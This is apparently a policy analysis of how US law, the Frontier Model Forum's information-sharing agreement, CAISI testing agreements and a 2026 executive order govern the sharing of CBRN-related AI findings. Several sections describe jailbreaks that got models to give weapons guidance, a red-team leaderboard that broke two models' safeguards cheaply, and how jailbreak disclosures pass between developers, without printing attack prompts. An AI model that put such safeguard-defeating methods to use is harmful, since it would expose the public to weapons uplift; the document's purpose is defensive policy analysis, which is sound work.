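The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure with other companies or the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, despite any other law, as long as it protects classified information. The company must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. Competitors that exchange these indicators or measures for a cybersecurity purpose do not violate antitrust law.

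Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability*, courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the rules of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Governments cannot use information they receive to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, but they may use it when writing cybersecurity regulations. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, the Act also exempts shared material from public records requests and preserves legal privileges, such as the confidentiality of a company's communications with its lawyers.

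These protections would remove most of the risks of reporting a CBRN finding, but the Act's definitions largely exclude such findings. The U.S. Code (2020) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may harm the security of that system or its data. The definition applies to four typical cases roughly as follows.

| What a developer wants to share | Does the 2015 Act protect it? | Why |
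|---|---|---|
| Signs that hackers are stealing model weights | Yes | The hackers are attacking an information system |
| A jailbreak that gets dangerous answers | Unclear | It defeats a security control, but the user wants information and may not harm any system |
| A user's suspicious questions about a pathogen | Probably not | Asking questions does not attack a system, and the Act excludes mere breaches of consumer terms of service |
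| A test result showing that a model can help with a biological weapon | No | Nobody has acted against an information system |

There is a reasonable case that the law protects sharing information about jailbreaks, because the U.S. Code's *Definitions* lists a method of defeating a security control among the threat indicators. But a court could decide that a filter on a chatbot's answers is not the kind of control Congress meant. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he told Roll Call, in *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), that the law would benefit from new definitions for terms such as distillation attacks.

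The Act mentions weapons of mass destruction only in its list of purposes for which officials may use what companies have shared. The U.S. Code allows the government to use cyber threat data to prevent a specific threat of death, including an attack with such a weapon. A company that shares evidence of hacking could help officials stop a chemical attack, but the Act does not protect a company that shares only evidence about the chemical weapon.

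### A law with an expiry date

The Act has also become unreliable. It expired on September 30, 2025, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) warned that companies might share less without it. Congress revived it on November 12, but only until January 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires*, 2025). It lapsed again for a few days before a funding law extended it to September 30, 2026, and restored the protection retroactively from the first expiry (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). Another stopgap then moved the deadline to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

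On December 8, three days before that deadline, the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the Act until March 19, 2027. *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending bill* (Matishak, 2026) attributes the series of short extensions to Republican opposition, particularly from Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal, and banks, utilities and other industries want one through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

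Paul objects to a renewal that doesn't ban government pressure on social media companies to restrict speech, an issue that has little to do with cyber threats. Paul is leaving the chair, and Matishak expects the Democratic senator Maggie Hassan to take over in 2027. Hassan has co-sponsored a ten-year extension without changes, which would end the uncertainty but leave CBRN findings outside the law.

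Daniel told Roll Call that there had not been "too much change" in information sharing without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. This is some evidence that legal protection matters less than industry groups suggest, at least to companies that already share. It is weak evidence about sharing CBRN findings, because cybersecurity firms had ten years to build habits and trust under the Act and may have expected Congress to restore it. AI developers have no such history with biological findings.

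### Public records, antitrust and ANCHOR-CI

Companies that send a CBRN finding to a federal agency have some protection from public records requests. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, exempts classified information and confidential business information. The business exemption may cover a developer's test results if the company normally keeps them private. It is less certain than the exemption in the 2015 Act because an agency or a court has to decide whether particular records qualify.

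A separate federal law protects "critical infrastructure information" that companies voluntarily give to the Department of Homeland Security. The definition in the U.S. Code includes information about physical as well as computer attacks, so it could cover a finding about a chemical attack on a water plant. A finding that a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus would fit the definition poorly because it doesn't concern any particular infrastructure. Reports to US states and the European Union fall under other confidentiality rules.

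**Antitrust** law is a concern because frontier developers compete, and regulators are suspicious when competitors pool information. In 2014, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department said jointly that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, because such information is usually technical and does not help companies coordinate prices. Their statement covers only cyber threats, and it does not prevent private lawsuits because it is only guidance on how the two agencies see the law.

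Hersman treats the 2014 statement as a precedent for AI, and the reasoning carries over because a description of a failed biological safeguard is just as technical as a description of malicious software. Hersman also suggests that companies could avoid exchanging data directly by sending it, anonymized, to a central body that would combine it. But if developers that share a finding also agree to delay their next models, they are limiting competition as well as sharing information. The statement gives little assurance that such an agreement would be legal, even if the delay would make everyone safer.

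The government's newest forum for such exchanges is ANCHOR-CI, short for Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure. In mid-2026, the Department of Homeland Security created it to replace a council it had dismantled 15 months earlier. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of council, including one for industries that do not fit the traditional sectors. AI developers might be able to join that one. The framework has an initial term of two years.

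The old council gave participants liability protections so that executives could discuss incidents as a group with less fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. ANCHOR-CI's charter omits those protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among health companies, has an interest in getting the protections back, and its security chief has called on the government to address the problem. ANCHOR-CI covers physical as well as cyber threats, so members could discuss a CBRN finding that affects a hospital or a water system, but they would have to rely on other laws for protection.

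### The case for a wider safe harbor

A safe harbor is a legal promise that sharing information in good faith will not be punished or used against the sharer. Hersman wants one for frontier developers, modeled partly on the 2015 Act, with firewalls that prevent shared threat data from being used for punitive regulation or law enforcement. Relief from liability and export controls could also draw companies into a permanent sharing center. The argument is that without protection, even a responsible company has reason to share too little, because it alone bears the legal risk of reporting a dangerous finding, while most of the safety benefit goes to the public and its competitors.

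Zhang and Henderson also raise a concern about fairness, because a few large developers can settle their questions about nuclear secrets in private conversations with officials, while smaller ones may have no such contacts. They want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises such questions and to publish guidance on how to test for them. These steps would help companies obey the existing law and may be easier to achieve than a new immunity.

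The main objection to a safe harbor is that it can protect negligence. A developer might release a model with a weak biological filter, learn that the filter fails, and promptly tell the government. If officials cannot use that report against the company, it may escape punishment for a release it should never have made. Other developers might learn to report every embarrassing fact early so that it is harder to use against them.

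The 2015 Act avoids part of this problem because it blocks lawsuits over sharing or receiving information, not lawsuits over careless product design. But under the Act, receiving a warning creates no duty to act on it. That rule is sensible for a company that receives thousands of minor cyber alerts a day. With CBRN weapons, a developer could hear from a rival that a jailbreak works on its model, leave the flaw open for months, and argue that the warning had imposed no obligation.

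A safe harbor for CBRN findings should therefore be narrower in some respects than the one in the 2015 Act. It could protect the message but leave regulators free to act on facts they learn elsewhere, and it could lapse if the company fails to fix a serious flaw within a reasonable time. Companies would share somewhat less under these terms than under full immunity, but the narrower protection is probably still better, because full immunity would weaken their reason to prevent the failures.

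Relief from export controls is easier to justify. A standing license that named the agencies and vetted specialists allowed to receive CBRN findings would let a developer warn them without risking prosecution. The license would not protect a careless company from lawsuits by its victims or action by a regulator.

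## Sharing between AI developers

Frontier developers have no safe harbor for CBRN findings, but six of them already exchange safety information under a private agreement that covers CBRN weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* made the agreement public in March 2025, after about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers. All of the Forum's members signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing is voluntary, and the information stays within the group.

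Before the agreement, the Forum briefed researchers at other member companies on jailbreaks that Anthropic had found and on OpenAI's threat reports. The agreement turned these occasional briefings into a permanent channel with rules about what may be shared.

### What members may share and how they may use it

The agreement's three categories are flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. Flaws include jailbreaks and attempts to corrupt a model's training data. Threats include people who try to break into models or manipulate them, and the technical traces they leave. Dangerous capabilities include helping with CBRN weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and acting autonomously.

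These categories do not clearly cover some dangerous users. Suppose someone asks plain questions about growing a pathogen and never tries to get around a safeguard. That person is not clearly a threat to the model, and the questions reveal no flaw or new capability. On a strict reading, a developer that bans the user cannot warn the other five under any category, and one of them may accept the same user the next day.

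The agreement also restricts how recipients may use what they learn. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all for safety and security.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection | Build better ways of spotting attackers, including profiles of them |
| Safe model development | Correct known safety gaps, for example by training on artificial data |
| Incident response | Prepare plans and countermeasures for particular threats |
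| Model evaluations | Design benchmarks and red-team exercises |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defenses against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Study how to develop and test models responsibly |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring | Detect odd behavior, intrusions and possible misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and close gaps in its own systems |

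Several of these uses overlap, but the list matters mostly because of the uses it excludes. A company may not use what it learns about a rival's model failures in a sales pitch, or use the rival's test results to make its own model more capable. The second rule is hard to enforce because competitors learn from a capability finding that a certain ability is possible, and their engineers cannot forget this when they return to other work.

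The Forum has only outlined its legal and technical arrangements, which are meant to keep exchanges confidential, protect the companies' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

### How a jailbreak reaches other developers

The Forum has not published its procedure, but the permitted uses imply a rough sequence. Suppose a developer's red team finds a way of wording requests that makes its model answer dangerous questions about biology. The team checks how many kinds of question the method works on, and the developer fixes its classifier. The developer then decides whether to tell other developers. Telling them means admitting a failure to competitors and giving them free help, though the admission is less damaging once the developer has fixed the flaw.

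If the developer goes ahead, it can send the method and some example requests through the Forum's channel, leaving out the model's dangerous answers. Safety staff at the other companies then try the method on their own models. Some models may resist it. If a model fails, its company can add the examples to its classifier's training data and search past conversations for signs that someone has already used the method. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a handful of examples.

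Recipients also need to know how urgent a warning is. In the summer of 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The scale scores a jailbreak on how much it lets attackers do beyond what their existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level if the formula misses something, but may not lower it.

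Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw just before then would have scored high because no other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. In November 2026, the Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compared this system to the scale the software industry uses for ordinary flaws.

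This kind of scale would be harder to use for CBRN weapons. Security engineers can run attack code to see whether it works, but nobody should make a nerve agent to test a recipe. To score how much an attacker gained, a company would need specialists who can judge a model's answer without testing it, and for nuclear weapons most of those specialists work for governments.

The sequence can also stop early when an outside researcher finds the jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers who report CBRN jailbreaks, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, both require non-disclosure agreements. It is unclear whether these agreements allow a researcher whose method works on several companies' models to warn the other companies. If they don't, the warning depends on whether the first company passes it on.

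### What the first year produced

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used this exchange to develop guidance and test data for biology and hacking requests that could have either harmless or harmful uses. In May, the Forum said the sharing had led to improvements at member companies.

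These results are hard to judge because the Forum gave no figures and described no particular case. "Concrete improvements" could mean that several companies closed a serious gap in their biological safeguards, or that someone added a few lines to a test set. The jailbreak collections are the most persuasive item because they are a specific product that safety teams can use directly. The Forum said in February that it would say more about the guidance and test data later in the year. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, which runs to the end of July, lists new briefs on CBRN testing and biological tools but no second progress report on sharing.

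The public had even less information before February. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an independent assessment of AI companies, called the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear.

### Do companies keep their promises to share?

The agreement followed eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 AI companies in 2023. Apple joined in 2024. One commitment was to share information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the companies had kept their commitments.

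Researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company, and the whole team settled disagreements. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

Four of the indicators concerned sharing. All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But only seven (43.8 percent) belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks, and most of those qualified through the Frontier Model Forum. Nine (56.3 percent) showed evidence of sharing with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic (12.5 percent) showed that they shared non-public information with a government, through their agreements with the institute.

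The Forum's six members had the six highest overall scores, averaging 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the rest. This does not show that membership made them behave better, because they are mostly large companies that signed the commitments early, and they may publish more about themselves for other reasons.

The scores are also a poor measure of sharing. A company could earn a point for belonging to a forum without ever sending a warning, while a company that warned its rivals in secret would score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies had not promised to publish most of this evidence and sometimes had no right to, such as when it included information they had shared with a government. The commitments were so vaguely worded that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores. The evidence also ends three months before the Forum's agreement, so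 it cannot show whether the agreement worked. The government figure is out of date too, because Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give CAISI early access to their models.

The research group SaferAI produced a second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scored the safety frameworks in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores are not due only to an impossible standard.

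Stelling and colleagues found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions. A company could keep a promise to share findings "as appropriate" while sharing nothing. The study scores frameworks as written, so companies may share more or less than their scores suggest. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that several companies had published fuller frameworks but that these still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

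Neither study can show whether warnings reach other developers in time for them to act, which is the most important question. To find out, outsiders would need to know how many warnings members send, how often a warning applies to the recipient's model, and how long repairs take. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public information on how much members use the channel. Totals for the whole group would hardly help attackers, so the usual reasons for secrecy mostly don't apply.

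### Cooperation against copying

The clearest recent example of rivals cooperating is Google, Anthropic and OpenAI warning each other about distillation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the companies wanted to detect copying by Chinese competitors. Distillation requires a model's answers to large numbers of questions. If a copier spreads those questions over several companies' services, each company sees only part of the activity, so sharing what they see helps all of them.

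Distillation also has legitimate uses. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models or to adapt them to fields such as the life sciences. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that researchers' use of distillation is largely seen as legitimate unless they are trying to build a commercial competitor.

Meserole's security argument to Congress is strongest for copies that their makers release openly. If the original model refuses every dangerous question, the copier will not learn the answers directly, but the copy may still gain general skill in biology or chemistry. Open release would then make that skill available to people the original developer would have banned.

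The companies also had unusually good reasons to cooperate. Copying threatened their own revenue, the suspected copiers were outside the group, and a warning about suspicious accounts does not embarrass the company that sends it. Companies have fewer of these reasons to share a warning about a failed biological safeguard. Still, members were exchanging jailbreaks before the report about copying appeared, so sharing does not require a commercial threat.

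Using the channel often to counter copying could also help with CBRN weapons, because staff who already know one another will find it easier to pass on an urgent warning. But the Forum might come to look like a way to keep out competitors. The agreement allows members to use shared information only for safety and security, and protecting the public is hard to distinguish from protecting a business when the threat is a cheaper rival. Meserole told Congress that official guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

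### The closed circle

The Forum gives practical reasons for its narrow scope. A limited list of serious risks lets it bring together the people who are building the defenses, and they are more likely to keep taking part if most of what they receive is useful. With a vaguer mandate, members might send one another many trivial reports while an important warning had no clear recipient. Trust is also easier to maintain in a small group, and companies share less when they fear that a message will help a competitor.

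The argument for limiting sharing to the most serious risks is convincing. Safety teams have limited time, and a report about a chatbot's rude answers should not take time away from one about nerve agents. The argument for sharing only within a closed group of developers is weaker. Attackers can choose whichever model is easiest to misuse, and the developers with the weakest safeguards may have the most to learn. However, each additional recipient of a jailbreak collection could leak it, and a company with poor security might be the worst place to send it.

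The Forum's six members do not include xAI, now called SpaceXAI, or any Chinese developer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported to xAI a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful requests, included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The Forum said in February 2026 that it planned to try sharing information with other frontier companies, and in May it was still working on this.

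Membership does not guarantee strong safeguards either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much it cost FAR.AI, the research organization Gleave leads, to reliably get four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but FAR.AI broke those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Google had belonged to the agreement for 16 months by then. Gemini 3.1 Pro is older than Fable 5, and the gap may reflect how much each company spends on filters or how many harmless requests it is willing to block. Even so, the result is evidence that sharing information does not by itself bring members up to the same standard.

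The agreement's text is unpublished, so outsiders do not know whether or how quickly a member must fix a flaw after a warning, or what happens if it misuses a rival's information. Publishing the rules would not reveal any jailbreaks, and it would let a company outside the Forum see what it would have to accept to join.

The laws on nuclear secrets and exports make some findings difficult to share even among members, partly because one member's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is based in London. Members can avoid much of this difficulty by sharing the jailbreak without the answer it produced. The jailbreak is enough to repair a filter, but it does not show the recipient how dangerous the model's knowledge is. Meserole told Congress that effective sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export law allow.

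Two proposals would let an outsider such as xAI learn about a jailbreak that works on its model without receiving the members' entire collection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, notify every affected developer at once and give them time to fix their models before publication. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposes a similar role for the government, with CAISI and the National Security Agency reproducing newly reported jailbreaks and testing them on models from across the industry (CNAS, 2026).

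## Developers giving governments early access and findings

CAISI can test a newly reported jailbreak on models from across the industry only if the companies give it access. Most leading American developers already do so voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, when the center was still the US AI Safety Institute, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. By then the Trump administration had renegotiated the two older agreements into what a spokesperson called "updated MOUs" (memorandums of understanding) in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

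Meta was a holdout, and in late June the White House was still pressing it to submit its models for review, as Hale reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

### What CAISI receives

Under the agreements, a developer lets CAISI test a model before and after its public release and carry out related research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

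Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A tester who asks the ordinary version for help with a pathogen will mostly get refusals, which show that the safeguards work but not what the model could do without them. The unprotected version shows what an attacker could get by finding a good jailbreak or stealing the weights. CAISI needs to test both versions because the difference between them shows how heavily public safety depends on the safeguards.

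The unprotected version is also the one a thief would most want, so each additional office with access adds some risk. NIST did not explain in its announcement how CAISI protects these versions.

Several parts of the government can see the results. Staff from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes. When the Commerce Department announced the taskforce in November 2024, its members included the agencies most likely to know whether a model's answer about a weapon is right: the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories.

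The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, although CAISI's official task is to lead unclassified tests. A nuclear laboratory could therefore compare a model's answers with classified information. This partly addresses Hersman's complaint that no classified channel exists, but permission to run a classified test falls well short of a standing exchange of intelligence.

CAISI can tell the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to fix. NIST calls these fixes voluntary. It did not make clear whether a developer must wait for CAISI's results before releasing a model, or whether the developer must hand over the results of its own tests.

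Sharing findings is especially important for CBRN weapons. Before a release, a company may spend months testing a model's knowledge of biology with outside specialists. If it shares the results with CAISI along with the model, CAISI's staff can start by checking whether the most worrying answers would really help someone make a weapon, instead of spending their limited time rediscovering those answers. A company that cooperates fully on access can therefore still withhold the most useful information.

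### The terms of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that added a second route for early access. He had planned to sign it on May 21 but postponed the signing because of objections to parts of the text, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the final order gives the government 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

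Some officials had wanted to go much further. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had proposed that developers prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified benchmarking process that measures how good models are at hacking. They must also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company has no guarantee of learning how the government reached its decision.

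A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", which get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order's 30 days of government access come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, although news reports generally describe them as a period before public release. Officials would therefore see a dangerous model before almost anyone else outside the company. But the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer a single day of access and still comply.

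The law firm Ropes & Gray considers the NSA's leading role significant because it puts an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial products (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The NSA has extensive hacking expertise and already has secure facilities, but Leicht and Phillips-Robins, both of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warn that security agencies tend toward secrecy and central control and have little experience with domestic regulation. They would rather start with voluntary reviews through CAISI, which they regard as the government's deepest source of AI expertise.

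The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use it to block a release, but they keep their powers under other laws, such as export controls. Ropes & Gray also warns that companies could come to feel obliged to accept review periods and lists of trusted partners. A developer that declined the review might, for instance, worry about losing government contracts.

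The order promises that government access will be subject to rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. But it also says it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer whose trade secrets leaked would need some other legal basis for a claim. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) therefore advises companies to consider, before taking part, how they would protect their models and confidential information.

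### What the order omits

The order does not mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and its benchmark measures only hacking. It gives no named role to the Energy Department or the health department. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the director of NIST, and the order does not name CAISI.

This omission matters less for general-purpose models, because those that are best at hacking tend to be good at science too. The government will probably see many of the relevant models anyway, and a developer could agree to let it test them for CBRN risks. But a model trained mainly for biology might score poorly on hacking and so not qualify, even if it could greatly help someone make a weapon.

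| | CAISI agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | CAISI, with help from other agencies | The NSA decides which models qualify |
| Timing | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
| What officials test | National security risks, including biology and chemistry | Hacking |
| Safeguards | Developers often reduce or remove them | Not specified |
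| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

CBRN findings therefore reach the government mainly through CAISI's agreements. Extending the order's benchmark to biology would help, but a 30-day window is much more useful for protecting software than for preparing for disease. Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, for example, used a private version of Anthropic's Mythos to find and patch flaws in their own software. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' head start might be all such defenders need.

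With a month's warning about a biological capability, officials could ask the developer to strengthen its filters or delay the release, but they could not prepare the country for an attack. Developing vaccines, building systems to detect outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment take far longer. The government would need to hear about such capabilities when early tests first suggest them, perhaps several models in advance.

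Leicht and Phillips-Robins identify two further limits of pre-release reviews. Some of the most serious risks may come from models that a company uses only internally. Safeguards also offer little assurance once a model's weights are public, so Leicht and Phillips-Robins want CAISI to develop tests for open models that assume the safeguards will fail.

### The clearinghouse and the AI-ISAC

The order also gave the Treasury 30 days, until July 2, to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can repair them, and several organizations may find the same flaw at once. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate these searches, check that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and help distribute patches.

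The clearinghouse deals with flaws in ordinary software, so it doesn't cover a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a chemical weapon. When the flaw is in a chatbot's filter, there is no patch to send to hospitals or banks. The clearinghouse's procedure could still be a useful template. A body that received reports of CBRN jailbreaks, checked them and told the affected developers which to fix first would do much of what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want from an independent clearinghouse.

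The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), the same kind of center as the existing Health-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security would use it to lead the sharing of information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The 2026 order gave closely related work to the Treasury without mentioning the AI-ISAC, and the government has published little about the progress of either effort.

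Even an active AI-ISAC would probably do little to counter CBRN weapons. Hersman notes that information sharing and analysis centers deal with cyber incidents and vulnerabilities, not classified threats to national security. A presidential memorandum signed three days after the order calls for partnerships to share threat intelligence, but Hersman finds that it also focuses on hacking.

### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

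The order was ten days old when the government showed how much power it still had over a release.

The dispute had been building since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Because the model was so good at hacking, Anthropic limited access to it and let defenders use it first, through a program called Project Glasswing. Major companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure, which helped persuade officials to consider tighter controls. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with added safeguards, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

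On June 12, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by subjecting them to export controls, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The controls took the models off the market altogether, possibly because an online service has foreign users and an AI company has foreign staff. The government also barred OpenAI from releasing its latest model to the public.

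Anthropic restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. Forlini reports that officials had worked with the company to strengthen the models' security. Officials lifted the restrictions on OpenAI at about the same time, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9 after working closely with the government.

According to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, officials acted because they feared the models' hacking abilities, and the immediate trigger was a vulnerability in the safeguards. Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow and argued that many publicly available models had the same vulnerability. If so, withdrawing two models would not have deprived attackers of much.

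These accounts may both be true. A jailbreak can work on many models and still be more dangerous on the most capable one, because the attacker gets more help from it. Whether the government overreacted depends on what the jailbreak let people do with Fable 5 that they could not do with other models. Testing the same jailbreak on several companies' models and comparing the results could have largely settled this.

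The government had no public standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify taking a model off the market. The framework the order called for was not due until August. Anthropic could not know in advance what officials would find unacceptable and had no established procedure for contesting their decision. Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe the standards as unknown and the legal authority as contested. They also suspect that passing the review depended at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety.

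The case concerned hacking, but it could affect what companies tell the government about biology. Leicht and Phillips-Robins imagine a developer that finds dangerous biological capabilities in its next model. If no law requires the company to report them, its executives might hesitate to approach the administration because of what happened in June 2026. Officials would then have less time to prepare.

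Companies kept cooperating. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. This suggests that companies will still provide access, possibly because they fear a ban if they refuse. It is weak evidence that they will be candid, because a company can hand over a model without pointing out its most alarming abilities. The threat of withdrawal is therefore probably more effective at getting companies to share models than at getting them to volunteer bad news about them.

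### The unpublished framework

The administration met its August deadline for the voluntary framework. An official announced that it was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it, as Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026).

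The next day, August 4, representatives of Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies went to Washington to review what Forlini describes as the current draft. It was unclear whether the text was final. More than a month later, the White House had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. Members of Congress attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists later made a related complaint in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) about relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

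Forlini could not establish whether the White House's motive was to protect national security, to avoid outside criticism or something else. There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. If its questions leaked, a developer could train a model to score below the threshold, and attackers could learn which kinds of attack worry the government most. Companies also want to protect their unreleased models from competitors, and the order promises them confidentiality.

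These reasons justify withholding the test questions and the details of particular models, but not the procedure. Attackers would gain almost nothing from knowing how long a review lasts, which official makes the decision, or how a company can challenge it. A new developer needs this information to decide whether to take part. The administration could publish the procedure and keep the benchmark classified.

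The secrecy also makes it hard to know whether the framework relates to CBRN weapons at all. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a way to test models' hacking abilities, which fits the text of the order. If officials have quietly added biological or chemical tests, developers outside the meetings may not know to prepare for them.

### From voluntary promises to demands

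In the fall the administration asked companies for more, still without a new law. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump. The commitment relies on independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). ABC News reported that by November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

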